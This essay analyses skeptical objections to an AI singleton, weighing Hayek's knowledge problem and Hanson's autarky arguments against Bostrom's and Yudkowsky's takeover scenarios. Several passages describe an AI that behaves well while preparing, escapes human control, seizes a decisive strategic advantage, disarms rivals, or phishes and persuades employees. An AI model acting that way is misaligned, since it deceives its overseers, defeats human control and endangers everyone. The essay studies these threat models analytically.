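# Skeptical Arguments Against a World-Ruling AI: Running the World Versus Stopping Rivals

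## What a singleton must be able to do

Writing on advanced AI often describes a scenario in which one AI system becomes the highest authority on Earth. Some skeptics argue that the world economy is too complex for a single mind to run, and others that no single project could outgrow everyone else. Still others argue that advanced AI will arrive as many separate services, or that an agent the size of the world would be overwhelmed by the work of coordinating its own parts. These objections, if true, would prove different things. An agent that cannot run the world may still be able to keep anyone else from challenging it, and it is not obvious that a ruler needs to do more than that.

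In the usual scenario, researchers build an AI that is good at AI research, and it starts to improve itself, slowly at first and then very fast. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes what might come next. The AI, now better than the rest of civilization combined at skills such as hacking, persuasion and strategy, makes a long-term plan. It behaves well while it prepares, escapes human control if necessary, and then acts openly. It then has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough for complete world domination. It uses this lead to shut out all competitors and becomes a "singleton", the one agency at the top of the world order.

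The winner could also be the people who own the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first developer of superintelligence to keep it under control and use it to win. They expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows by itself. The leader then turns that lead into military technology, such as missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Finally, it forces every other AI program to stop, by threat or by attack. This last step doesn't require the winner to manage the world's economy, but the capabilities the paper lists include automating key industries, so the winner would still have to run some of it.

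### The two powers in Bostrom's definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. They also include the ability to exert "effective control over major features of its domain", such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

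A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble to colonize space. Whether something is a singleton also depends on who is within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies nearby.

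The power to prevent threats is domination, the ability to stop any rival from endangering one's position. The power of effective control belongs to administration, or running a society, but Bostrom's two examples, taxation and drawing borders, require very little of it. A tax collector has to know roughly what there is to take and be able to take it. Whoever draws borders decides who holds which land but need not manage how it is farmed. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a short encyclopedia entry, likewise says that a singleton need not micromanage its domain, as long as what happens there stays within strict limits. Bostrom even imagined a machine whose subjects would hardly notice it.

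The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, modeled a ruler of roughly this kind. Thompson's AI has no rivals and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips, and humans produce zinc. In each period it can buy the zinc, seize all of it, or tax it. Buying pays the AI least, so it never buys. Let S be what it gets from seizing everything in the first period, s the smaller amount it gets in each later period, once people have lost much of their reason to produce, and T the yearly tax take, with S larger than T and T larger than s. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much the AI values the next period relative to the present one. Taxing forever is then worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), rearrange, and taxing turns out at least as good whenever

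δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the future output that the AI forfeits by seizing everything, discounted by one period, and the right side is the extra it gains by seizing today. Suppose seizure brings 100 units at once and 10 a year afterwards, while a tax brings 40 every year. The AI then taxes if δ is at least two thirds. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 units and seizing 190, whereas at 0.5, seizing is worth 110 and taxing 80. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient, and so to tax.

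The AI in this model administers very little. It chooses what share of output to take and leaves people enough to keep them working. Thompson suggests that it might also commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap, because people who trust the rate will produce more. It never decides who digs or where, and it has better uses for its processing power. The model assumes that the AI can collect, so it is poor evidence that taxing a planet would be easy, but it does show how a ruler could live off an economy it doesn't know how to plan.

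A ruler's control over an economy can range from a flat tax to full central planning. With increasing control, it could tax some goods more heavily than others, ration electricity, license factories, and eventually set every output and price. Even an agent that cares only about rivals needs some of this control, since it must watch laboratories and weapons and perhaps decide who gets the most advanced chips. Running the world and dominating it therefore differ in degree, and a proof that nobody could plan an entire economy would not rule out more limited control.

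Suppose an agent could block every threat but do nothing else. It would not strictly meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because it could not levy taxes or settle borders. It would end any arms race that might endanger it, but it could do little about extreme inequality, which Bostrom also lists among the problems a singleton might solve. People would still govern themselves, but the agent would pose most of the danger that people fear from a hostile AI, because they could never remove it or build anything it considered a threat, and they would have no defense if it turned on them.

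An agent that can stop any rival is unlikely to stay limited to that. It could also demand payment, much as the feudal lords Thompson mentions took tribute from their serfs. Its power to stop rivals would therefore give it a crude power to tax, but not the knowledge of how to run a steel mill.

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of the chapter on decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's book. In the comments, Diego Caleiro proposed a singleton almost as limited as this, which would specialize in checking runaway evolutionary competition and have no other powers. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a singleton with so limited a capacity would not be very important, and he was unsure what it would even mean. His doubt came from a disagreement about what makes the long-run future go well. An agent could have little effect on how well that future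 goes and still be impossible to depose.

### Having the option to rule

Whether a project will attain a decisive strategic advantage is also a separate question from whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom considers them one after the other, according to KatjaGrace's summary of his chapter.

How big an advantage counts as decisive depends on the definition. Bostrom describes it only as a level of advantage sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is more exact, requiring the leader to have effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the threshold changes over time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder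 than destroying it, because a dominator may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. A machine that could destroy civilization, but would destroy itself in the process, would not have a decisive strategic advantage, even though it would be catastrophic.

In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already defined a term that separates having the option to become a singleton from using it. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that any small group could outgrow the rest of the world economy and who had warned against talk of "total tech wars". Yudkowsky preferred the term "winner-take-all", which he applied to a technology if, other things being equal, "a local entity tends to end up with the option of becoming" a singleton in Bostrom's sense. "Local" means one group or system, as opposed to the world at large. The technology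 creates the option, and the definition leaves open whether the entity takes it and what it does to anyone afterwards.

Hanson replied that in that case the two of them needed new terms for the properties of a technology that might lead to such an option. His complaint was fair, because the definition describes an outcome but not its causes, and so gives no reason to expect that outcome. Still, under this definition, a skeptic about capability has to deny that any one agent would ever have the option.

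The early nuclear age shows that an option can go unused. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the United States had the bomb for some years before the Soviet Union did, and that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947 and win outright. The United States held back, and the Cold War followed. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post disagreed about whether it could have won. One thought the Americans could have hit Soviet cities with their few bombs and built more while the enemy was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. A third said the Americans would have found it very hard to stay dominant.

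Human restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence about what an AI would do. Bostrom, in KatjaGrace's summary, argues that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it. One commenter tied this to risk, arguing that a government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of hegemony and ruin, while a machine with no aversion to risk might accept it. A skeptic who says only that a sensible AI would not want to rule leaves open whether it could.

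### Sorting the objections

One way to test an objection is to grant it in full and ask whether an agent with that limitation could still stop every rival. If it could, the objection concerns administration, and a ruler that only needs to dominate can tolerate the limitation. Otherwise, the objection concerns domination and challenges the scenario itself.

For this test, a rival is an agent or coalition that could threaten the ruler's supremacy, whether from outside or from within the ruler's own system. An AI that only runs a greenhouse is not a rival. SteveG, a commenter on the 2014 post, argued that no AI could count on being the only one, because another might survive in some niche or escape at near the speed of light, and hunting down all of them would be a huge task. Sebastian Hagen answered that the ruler need not be alone, and only has to monitor the others and limit how much power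 they can acquire. Hagen's reply fits Bostrom's definition better, since a singleton may contain any number of independent agents.

Some objections about domination imply that no one could get far enough ahead, and others that no one could stay ahead. The difference matters because a ruler that loses its position after ten years may already have done irreversible things. Staying ahead is a problem even if humans win. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that wins the AI race may be unable to stay stable at home.

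An invented objection shows how the test works. A skeptic might say that no AI could ever run the world's bakeries, because only the local baker knows how much bread a street will want on a wet Tuesday. If so, an AI that tried would leave empty shelves in one town and stale loaves in the next. But it could still cut the power to a competitor's data center, so the objection is about running the world rather than stopping rivals. The skeptic might add that the AI's engineers and guards have to eat. They do, but the AI can buy bread or collect it as a tax without running the bakeries.

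A skeptic might claim that every advance in AI reaches all developers overnight, along with the hardware to run it. If so, an agent in the lead could not stop its competitors, because they would have anything it invented to use against them by the next day. This objection concerns domination, since it implies that no one could get far enough ahead. The claim about hardware matters because if only the designs leaked, a developer with ten times as many chips might still pull away, and granting the objection would no longer rule out domination.

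For the last argument, suppose that an AI does pull far ahead and disarms everybody. But the instructions for building its equal fit on a memory stick and run on any laptop, and no search can find every copy, so somebody eventually builds its equal. This argument is also about domination, but here the difficulty is staying ahead.

Real objections often don't fit neatly into one class, because the same sentence can have either meaning. "No AI could keep track of everything that happens on Earth" is an objection to administration if "everything" means orders, stocks and prices, but to domination if it means every workshop where someone might be building a competitor. A skeptic who makes this objection has to say which they mean.

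## The objection that no single mind can plan an economy

The best-known argument that nobody could run a whole economy comes from a dispute about socialism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace it to Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not use its resources efficiently, because factories and machines that nobody may own or sell have no real market prices. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. Economists already described markets as if an auctioneer called out a price for everything, saw which goods ran short and which piled up, and adjusted prices until supply matched demand. According to Streetwise Professor's 2026 blog post *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, Lange and Lerner took their idea from this description and proposed that the state do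 the auctioneer's job.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) granted that if somebody knew what everyone wanted and what resources existed, the problem of finding the best use for those resources would be "purely one of logic". But he argued that this knowledge exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of millions of people, so no single mind ever has all of it.

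Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge from knowledge of "time and place". Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and a panel of well-chosen experts might have most of it. Knowledge of time and place is about particular circumstances, often brief ones. Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and somebody who knows of surplus stock to draw on when a delivery fails. A planner who works from statistics will miss all this, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

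The man on the spot has the opposite problem, since he knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The price of tin rises, which gives everyone who uses it a reason to use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and so on through everything made of tin or its substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know why tin became scarcer. The rest only need to know how scarce it has become, which they can learn from the price.

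Another part of the argument concerns knowledge that doesn't exist yet. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in a 2023 comment for Project Syndicate, reads Hayek as concerned with the creation of information as much as its use. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *AI won't fix central planning* develops this point, arguing that nobody knows whether a certain product will sell to certain customers at a certain price until an entrepreneur tries it. Even a failed attempt gives competitors information that didn't exist before.

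### Too many equations or missing data

Lange took the objection to be about computation. According to Cosmos Institute, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought an electronic computer could solve the economy's equations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to plan the Soviet economy. The proposal worried US officials enough that the CIA set up a task force, but the Soviet authorities found the network too expensive. Chile's socialist government tried a similar system using telex in 1971, and the coup of 1973 ended it.

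Hayek's objection to central planning was that nobody can fill in the numbers in the planner's equations. A computer that solves a billion equations in a second still can't account for a lathe in some workshop being free on Thursdays unless somebody reports it or a sensor picks it up. On this epistemic reading, a planner needs access to people's circumstances more than it needs speed. If the difficulty is instead the number of equations, better computers will eventually remove it, and an advanced AI would make a very good planner.

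The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people may be unable to report what they know even if they want to, because "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, constantly makes small steering corrections but usually can't describe them. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Hayek's shipper presents a different obstacle, since the shipper could in principle telephone a planning office whenever a hold was empty.

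These obstacles call for different remedies, so whether AI "solves the knowledge problem" has to be judged separately for each one. Cheap sensors and good communications would help with facts that people could report but don't. A system that learns from examples might acquire a skill that nobody can put into words. Neither would reveal whether customers will like a product that nobody has made yet.

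In *AI and Political Economy*, Robson and Tosi combine the problems of computation and access. They argue that to allocate resources correctly, an AI would have to track the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world economy as those thoughts change. It would also have to model all the other AIs that buy and sell, including their models of each other. Robson and Tosi call this impossible, but a planner could do a tolerable job without a complete model of anybody's brain. Their argument therefore works better against perfect planning than against planning that is good enough. They also allow for an exception in which nearly all citizens agree to let their AIs synchronize, but an AI that had already taken over would not need that agreement.

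### The argument in its current form

Cosmos Institute's main example of tacit knowledge is a bank manager who meets a local business owner about extending a loan and feels that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but she experiences them all at once and could not list them. An optimist would reply that a model trained on video and audio could learn to detect the same signs. Cosmos Institute takes this reply seriously, because driving used to be a standard example of tacit knowledge and good self-driving cars now exist.

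It answers that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, while the bank manager has to interpret what another person means. She also has her own reputation at stake, and her questions change how the conversation goes. The institute argues that training data can't capture all of this because somebody has already decided what to record. A dataset may include the transcript and some financial figures but omit the handshake.

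None of this shows that a machine would make worse loans. Banks eventually learn who has repaid, so they could compare the manager's record with a model's, and it wouldn't matter whether the model felt any personal risk. Polanyi said that lessons in the theory of the motorcar can't replace a driver's skill. That is still true, but self-driving cars learned from examples instead. The institute argues more convincingly that a system may fail to notice that its categories no longer fit. A model that scores borrowers on past patterns could miss a new kind of business, and nobody would find out until later.

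The Walkman is a stronger example. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched a portable tape player that could not record. Sony's market research had consistently found no demand for one, but Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach. According to Cosmos Institute, more survey data would not have helped, because people wanted a Walkman partly because it existed. If this is right, even a planner with perfect records of everyone's present wishes would miss the wants that new products create.

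A central planner can run experiments too. It could make ten thousand Walkmans, put them in shops and see what happens, though it would have to wait for the results like anyone else. Sony was itself a hierarchy, in which one senior man overruled his colleagues. But a planned economy lacks outsiders who can go ahead with their own money after the planner has refused. A single planner would probably try fewer strange ideas, and might stop trying the ones it had wrongly dismissed. That would make it slower to innovate than a good market, but it is hard to say how much slower, because it could run many trials at once and has no career to protect.

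The AI company Thinking Machines has built a business strategy on the same argument. The company's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) cites Hayek and Polanyi, and attributes the failure of central planning to the nature of productive knowledge rather than to a shortage of intelligence. Chefs and shopkeepers keep revising what they know as they work, so any record of it is soon out of date. A centralized AI that tried to collect all this knowledge would have the same trouble as a planning ministry. The company therefore wants many AIs that their users can adapt. It sells tools for adapting them, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

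Thinking Machines makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where AI already advances rapidly without human participation. In both, the goal is fixed and easy to state, and there is no hidden knowledge. This exception usefully limits Hayek's claim by making the difficulty depend on the task. An agent might be hopeless at running restaurants and still be unbeatable at tasks where it can specify its goal and observe the information it needs.

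### If local knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the most careful reply. They ask whether Hayek's conclusion would hold if AI could do all the cognitive work humans do. Their model adapts a standard economic theory about who should own a firm's assets. It has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. The parties first agree who owns the cafés. Each then makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something together and divide the proceeds.

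They divide them by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties arrive in random order. The managers can work with headquarters but not directly with each other. The three parties can arrive in six orders. In three of these, a given manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what that manager could produce alone. In one, the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining two, the manager arrives last.

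Let v be what a little extra effort by the manager adds when the manager and headquarters have one café between them. If headquarters owns both cafés and can coordinate them, this becomes λv, where λ is at least 1. A manager who owns a café and works alone gets only a fraction α of v. The return when all three work together is the same whoever owns what, so only the other cases matter. Under central ownership they give the manager a return of λv/6, and under local ownership v/6 + αv/2. The manager therefore has more reason to invest under central ownership when

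λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. For example, if a manager could achieve a fifth as much alone, coordination has to raise the return to effort by more than 60 percent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's argument by supposing that each café is worthless without local knowledge that its manager can't hand over. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it can run only one when it works with one manager, so there is nothing to coordinate and λ drops out. The manager's return is v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so the managers should own the cafés.

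AI changes this result in two ways. First, it can turn local knowledge into something headquarters can store and copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that learn rules of thumb from the records of skilled workers, and to Walmart's analysts in Arkansas, who may know more about a shop's customers than the shopkeeper would. Once knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

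The second channel is processing capacity. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can handle the information from only K of them. The condition for central ownership is then

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and α again at one fifth, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs λ above about 12. If it can handle all hundred, λ only has to exceed about 1.2. A better AI raises K, so central ownership is worthwhile in more cases.

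The algebra is sound, but AI enters the model only through the assumption that local knowledge becomes transferable, and the model doesn't show how much of it will. The model also compares central ownership with managers who can't trade with each other, so it leaves out the price system through which Hayek's tin users coordinate without a headquarters. It treats local knowledge as something that already exists and only needs transferring, so it can't account for the invention of new products like the Walkman. The result answers Hayek's points about dispersed and tacit knowledge but mostly doesn't address how knowledge is created.

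The early evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review has a similar limit. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away samples. By 1991 Walmart was generating orders for each store automatically. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. These examples show that headquarters can take over many decisions that local managers used to make. But Mrs. Fields and Walmart bought their supplies and sold their products in markets, so they didn't have to work out what goods such as flour were worth, and competitors would take their customers if they chose badly.

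Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also name several forces that would favor decentralization. Some situations are so rare that there is little data to learn from, and some people's tastes are too peculiar to predict. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program does better next to the exchange, and a rover on Mars has to act for itself. Even AIs can't write contracts that cover every contingency, so some of them may need the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. Competition and privacy laws can block central control, and people may simply want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though perhaps not steadily, because quick local decisions work better in turbulent periods. An AI ruler could repeal the laws, but it would still face signal delays.

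### A planner with unlimited computing power

Edward Parson's *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy, sets aside the computational objection by assuming that the AI has no binding limits on computation. Parson finds that whether it could then do better than markets depends on how it gives its instructions.

Max could tell each factory how much to make, as Soviet planners did. Parson argues that this would still work badly, because the people who carry out the plan have interests of their own. If Max will base next year's target on this year's output, a factory manager who can make a thousand tractors a year has a reason to make eight hundred and report that as the limit, and faster computers don't change that incentive.

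Max could instead set prices, as Lange proposed, which doesn't necessarily have this problem. Parson prefers a third arrangement, "Pigovian Max". Economists call a tax Pigovian if it makes people pay for the harm they do to others. Markets would set prices as they do now, and Max would add a tax or subsidy to every price in the economy. If a ton of steel sold for $500 and making it did $50 of damage to the neighbors, Max would add a $50 tax. Max could also restrain monopolies. Under further assumptions, it could raise all its revenue by taxing gains that don't affect behavior. For example, someone who would have sold a painting for $60 but gets $100 would still sell it if Max took $30.

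This would leave the man on the spot in place and let Max use the information in market prices without having to replace it. Parson lists many remaining difficulties, including how Max would get its data, how finely it should set its taxes, whether variety and innovation would survive, and who would define the social welfare it pursues. But the design matters for the question of rule because a ruler who can't plan an economy can still greatly change what the economy does while leaving people to make their own decisions.

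### From planning to takeover

Most writers who apply Hayek to AI are not discussing takeover. Cosmos Institute, Robson and Tosi, and the Streetwise Professor blog all argue against the hope that AI will make central planning work. Thinking Machines argues for a kind of product. In September 2026, Adam Thierer used Hayek in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* to argue against governments that want new powers over AI. Acemoglu had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that large technology companies are centralizing information, so anyone who values decentralization may need to regulate them.

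Few people have used this argument against a world-ruling AI. The plainest attempt is *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots* (2016), a short article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market organization. Its author starts from the impossibility of collecting all the information behind millions of economic decisions, and concludes that AI will not take over. But the author moves from whether an AI could know enough to control the world to whether it could "dominate a race of sentient beings", and links the two questions through unpredictability. Chaos and quantum physics, the author argues, would keep even an omniscient AI from knowing the weather two days ahead. Forecasters already predict the weather that far ahead fairly well, and people resisting an AI would face the same unpredictability. Generals have also won wars without being able to foresee how they would go, so dominating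 people may not require such foresight.

In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue against the singleton, which they define as a single system or committee with total control over the world. They argue that complete centralization is harder than it looks because so much knowledge is missing from any training data. To collect it, the planner would need a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person, and perhaps a probe in every brain. It would also meet resistance, as states often have when they tried to make their subjects easier to monitor. But in a footnote they concede that an AI could take over the world without being able to optimize it, and point out that many governments rule territories they badly mismanage. The knowledge problem therefore doesn't count against takeover. Their point about resistance still does if people resist surveillance successfully,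 but it rests on the history of states rather than on Hayek's economics.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes closer to an argument about domination. In an essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee predicted a competitive economy rather than a singleton, partly because important knowledge is "locked up in the brains and private databases of millions". If an AI needs that knowledge to become powerful, it would rise more slowly because the knowledge is so dispersed. A reader asked why an AI couldn't persuade those people to help. One reply was that an AI couldn't do this much faster than a human, since employees become suspicious when a stranger asks them oddly specific questions. Another reader doubted that they would, because large organizations keep falling for phishing emails. Suspicious employees might delay an AI that starts with nothing, but they are less of an obstacle to one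 whose owners already have access to thousands of companies.

An essay on the blog From the New World contrasts economists with effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk. The author describes economists as believing that progress depends on taking part in a vast network of human relationships, and that AI is outside this network. The author rejects "foom", the idea that an AI will suddenly improve itself to a superhuman level, but mainly because progress in machine learning has needed many engineers and many different methods. This argument is about how fast one project can grow and does not depend on Hayek's ideas.

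Even if Hayek was right and no AI will ever plan an economy as well as a market would, planning badly would not overthrow an AI ruler. It would waste resources and leave its subjects poorer than they need to be. Shops would run out of some goods and have too much of others, and new products would come late or never. Acemoglu's own example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. Stalin ruled for another twenty years after the famine.

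Waste can bring down a ruler who has a competitor, but a singleton would have no competitor that it couldn't stop from arming. If two powers of similar size face each other and one plans badly, the other may eventually afford a better army. A skeptic could say that this happened to the Soviet Union. Bad planning matters more for an AI that is still competing for first place, but such an AI doesn't need to plan an economy when it can buy what it wants.

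A ruler that doesn't care about welfare could also make planning easier by making the economy worse. Hayek noted that economic problems arise only because things change, and that planning would be much less difficult if a planner could fix detailed plans years ahead and keep to them. A government that wants its people to prosper can't do that, but a machine that wants only electricity and computer chips could ban most new products and ration the rest. The Cosmos Institute's closing objection is that the plan would destroy the system it had to model, but this would deter only a ruler who valued that system.

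The ruler could also leave the markets running and tax them, as Thompson's AI does with its zinc producers. Drago and Laine hope that tacit knowledge will keep humans relevant, and in this case it might. An AI that depends on what people know has a reason to keep them alive and fairly free. People would still have no way to remove it, unless it also couldn't find out who was building a rival.

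## The objection that no small group can outgrow the world economy

Hayek's argument is about what a ruler could do with an economy it already controlled, while Robin Hanson's is about the earlier stage when a small group or a single machine still has to become stronger than everyone else combined. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), Hanson argued that futurists keep imagining technologies that need far too little from the rest of the world. His examples include space colonies that make almost everything themselves and refrigerator-sized factories that can build any product, including copies of themselves. Economists call this self-sufficiency autarky. Hanson suspected that it appeals to people because their distant ancestors lived in small tribes that met nearly all their own needs.

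Hanson argues that modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labor. A shop sells goods made far away, using parts and materials from still other places, and transporting them all costs little compared with the gains from regional specialization. Innovation depends on the same network. For example, each generation of computer chips is harder to design than the last, and progress continues because a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions had little contact, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

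A local takeover, which Hanson called a "local singularity", would break this pattern. A small country or a large company would make a sudden advance that helps it make further advances, until it could take over everything before anyone stopped it. Hanson argued that this requires an autonomous technology, meaning one where progress depends only on earlier progress in the same field, which a small group can keep producing by itself. The technology must also be so powerful that progress in this one field is enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

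Many technologies have only one of these properties. A small team can improve a chess program for years with little outside help, but the program would not help anyone conquer a country. Jet fighters help win wars, but building them takes alloys, electronics and fuel from thousands of suppliers. People who expect a local takeover by AI have to argue that AI research will have both properties, although it currently depends on some of the most complicated products in the world economy.

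Hanson conceded that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible, and said the question was whether people would think it worth the sacrifice. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a government or an AI that wanted supremacy might accept years of inefficiency to get it, even if most people won't give up the benefits of trade to live on a tropical island.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

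*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart wanted a team that used its own tools to build better tools, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

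Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, two of which keep the gap small. When firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers share in its gains, and when information leaks, others copy the winner. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, when one form of life apparently eliminated every trace of any others.

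Yudkowsky's post *Total Nano Domination* replies to this objection using nanotechnology as a simpler case than AI. Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, so better software in his lab did not improve the chips or make the power cheaper. A discovery that a group keeps secret can speed up only the group's own work. If a company does a tenth of the work that goes into its product and learns to do that part at half the cost, the product becomes 5 percent cheaper. If the company did all the work, and the discovery applied to all of it, the cost would fall by half, and the company could put the savings into finding the next improvement.

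A factory that assembles things from atoms could make its own solar cells, computers and more factories, so it might come close to doing all the work a group needs done. According to Yudkowsky, such a group would hardly need the outside economy and would keep its gains to itself, so small leads would compound. He illustrated this with a race between countries that can run human minds as software at ten thousand times normal speed. One country finds a way to make its minds think 50 percent faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. Fifty minutes is about a year to these minds, so the country gets an extra half year of research, in which it may well find the next improvement. Today, a laboratory result of that size changes little until somebody has built a new chip factory.

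Yudkowsky didn't expect events to go this way, and he conceded that a week's lead in self-copying machines might not be enough to win, because the leader would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing. He also granted that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25, 50 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from somewhere else, so there may never be a time when one country has the technology and the others have nothing. By the time one country's machines could copy themselves from whatever lay around, many other countries would have machines that could do it from prepared materials, and the nuclear powers would still have their missiles.

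Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, with no state or company ever getting a sudden advantage, mainly because design takes so many people. People control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers around the world to make computers do what people want. But this concession holds only as long as design needs millions of people. A group whose machines can also do the research no longer depends on outsiders for its last big input, and Yudkowsky thought AI would make that possible.

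Hanson replied that production can be automated without being local. Different groups could each automate one stage of manufacturing and ship the results to one another. Large plants often have lower unit costs, because the output of a plant that processes bulk materials grows with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows roughly with its surface area. By this rule, a plant with twice the capacity costs only about 60 percent more. Yudkowsky answered that computers do most of their work on general-purpose chips, even though sending the work to faster specialized machines elsewhere would cost almost nothing. Hanson observed that computing was becoming less local. That trend has continued, and most people now use AI that runs in a distant data center. This supports Hanson's view about where production happens, but it also gives a few companies a great deal of computing power.

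Hanson added that the more manufacturing depends on distant suppliers, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky thought an AI could order a few proteins by mail and use them to start a molecular industry. Hanson found this an extreme assumption, because it would require knowing how to turn those proteins into a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. They disagreed mostly about how far intelligence can replace an industrial base, and neither had much evidence about an AI that capable.

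Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether sharing advances would help. Yudkowsky described three possible landscapes. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody gets far ahead even if nobody shares. In the second, one competitor pulls away unless they all share their advances. The third contains cliffs, where a single discovery lets somebody take over despite earlier sharing. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in the second and AI in the third. Hanson replied that a claim so far outside past experience needed a very good argument, and that Yudkowsky hadn't yet given one.

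### Hanson's later position

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson restated the objection in a blog post called *AI risk again*. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson expects that sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI, it will go through a transition of roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster. But Hanson doubts that one venture could grow this fast alone, because single innovations have almost always been tiny compared with the world economy. The three largest, which led to humans, farming and industry, each transformed large parts of the world that existed before them. To outgrow everyone else, a venture would have to keep all others from using its key innovation throughout its explosive growth.

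A month later, in the Quillette article *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson put the probability of the full scenario at "much less than one percent". That scenario also requires the AI to become an agent and its goals to change radically without its owners noticing. On the growth part, he argued that advances are rarely very sudden, that they rarely improve a wide range of abilities, and that one project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long, so all three together must be rarer still. In an online discussion of the article, a commenter pointed out that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would make fast progress and improve at many tasks. For example, if each of the three had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand, but if the second always came with the first, it would be one in a hundred.

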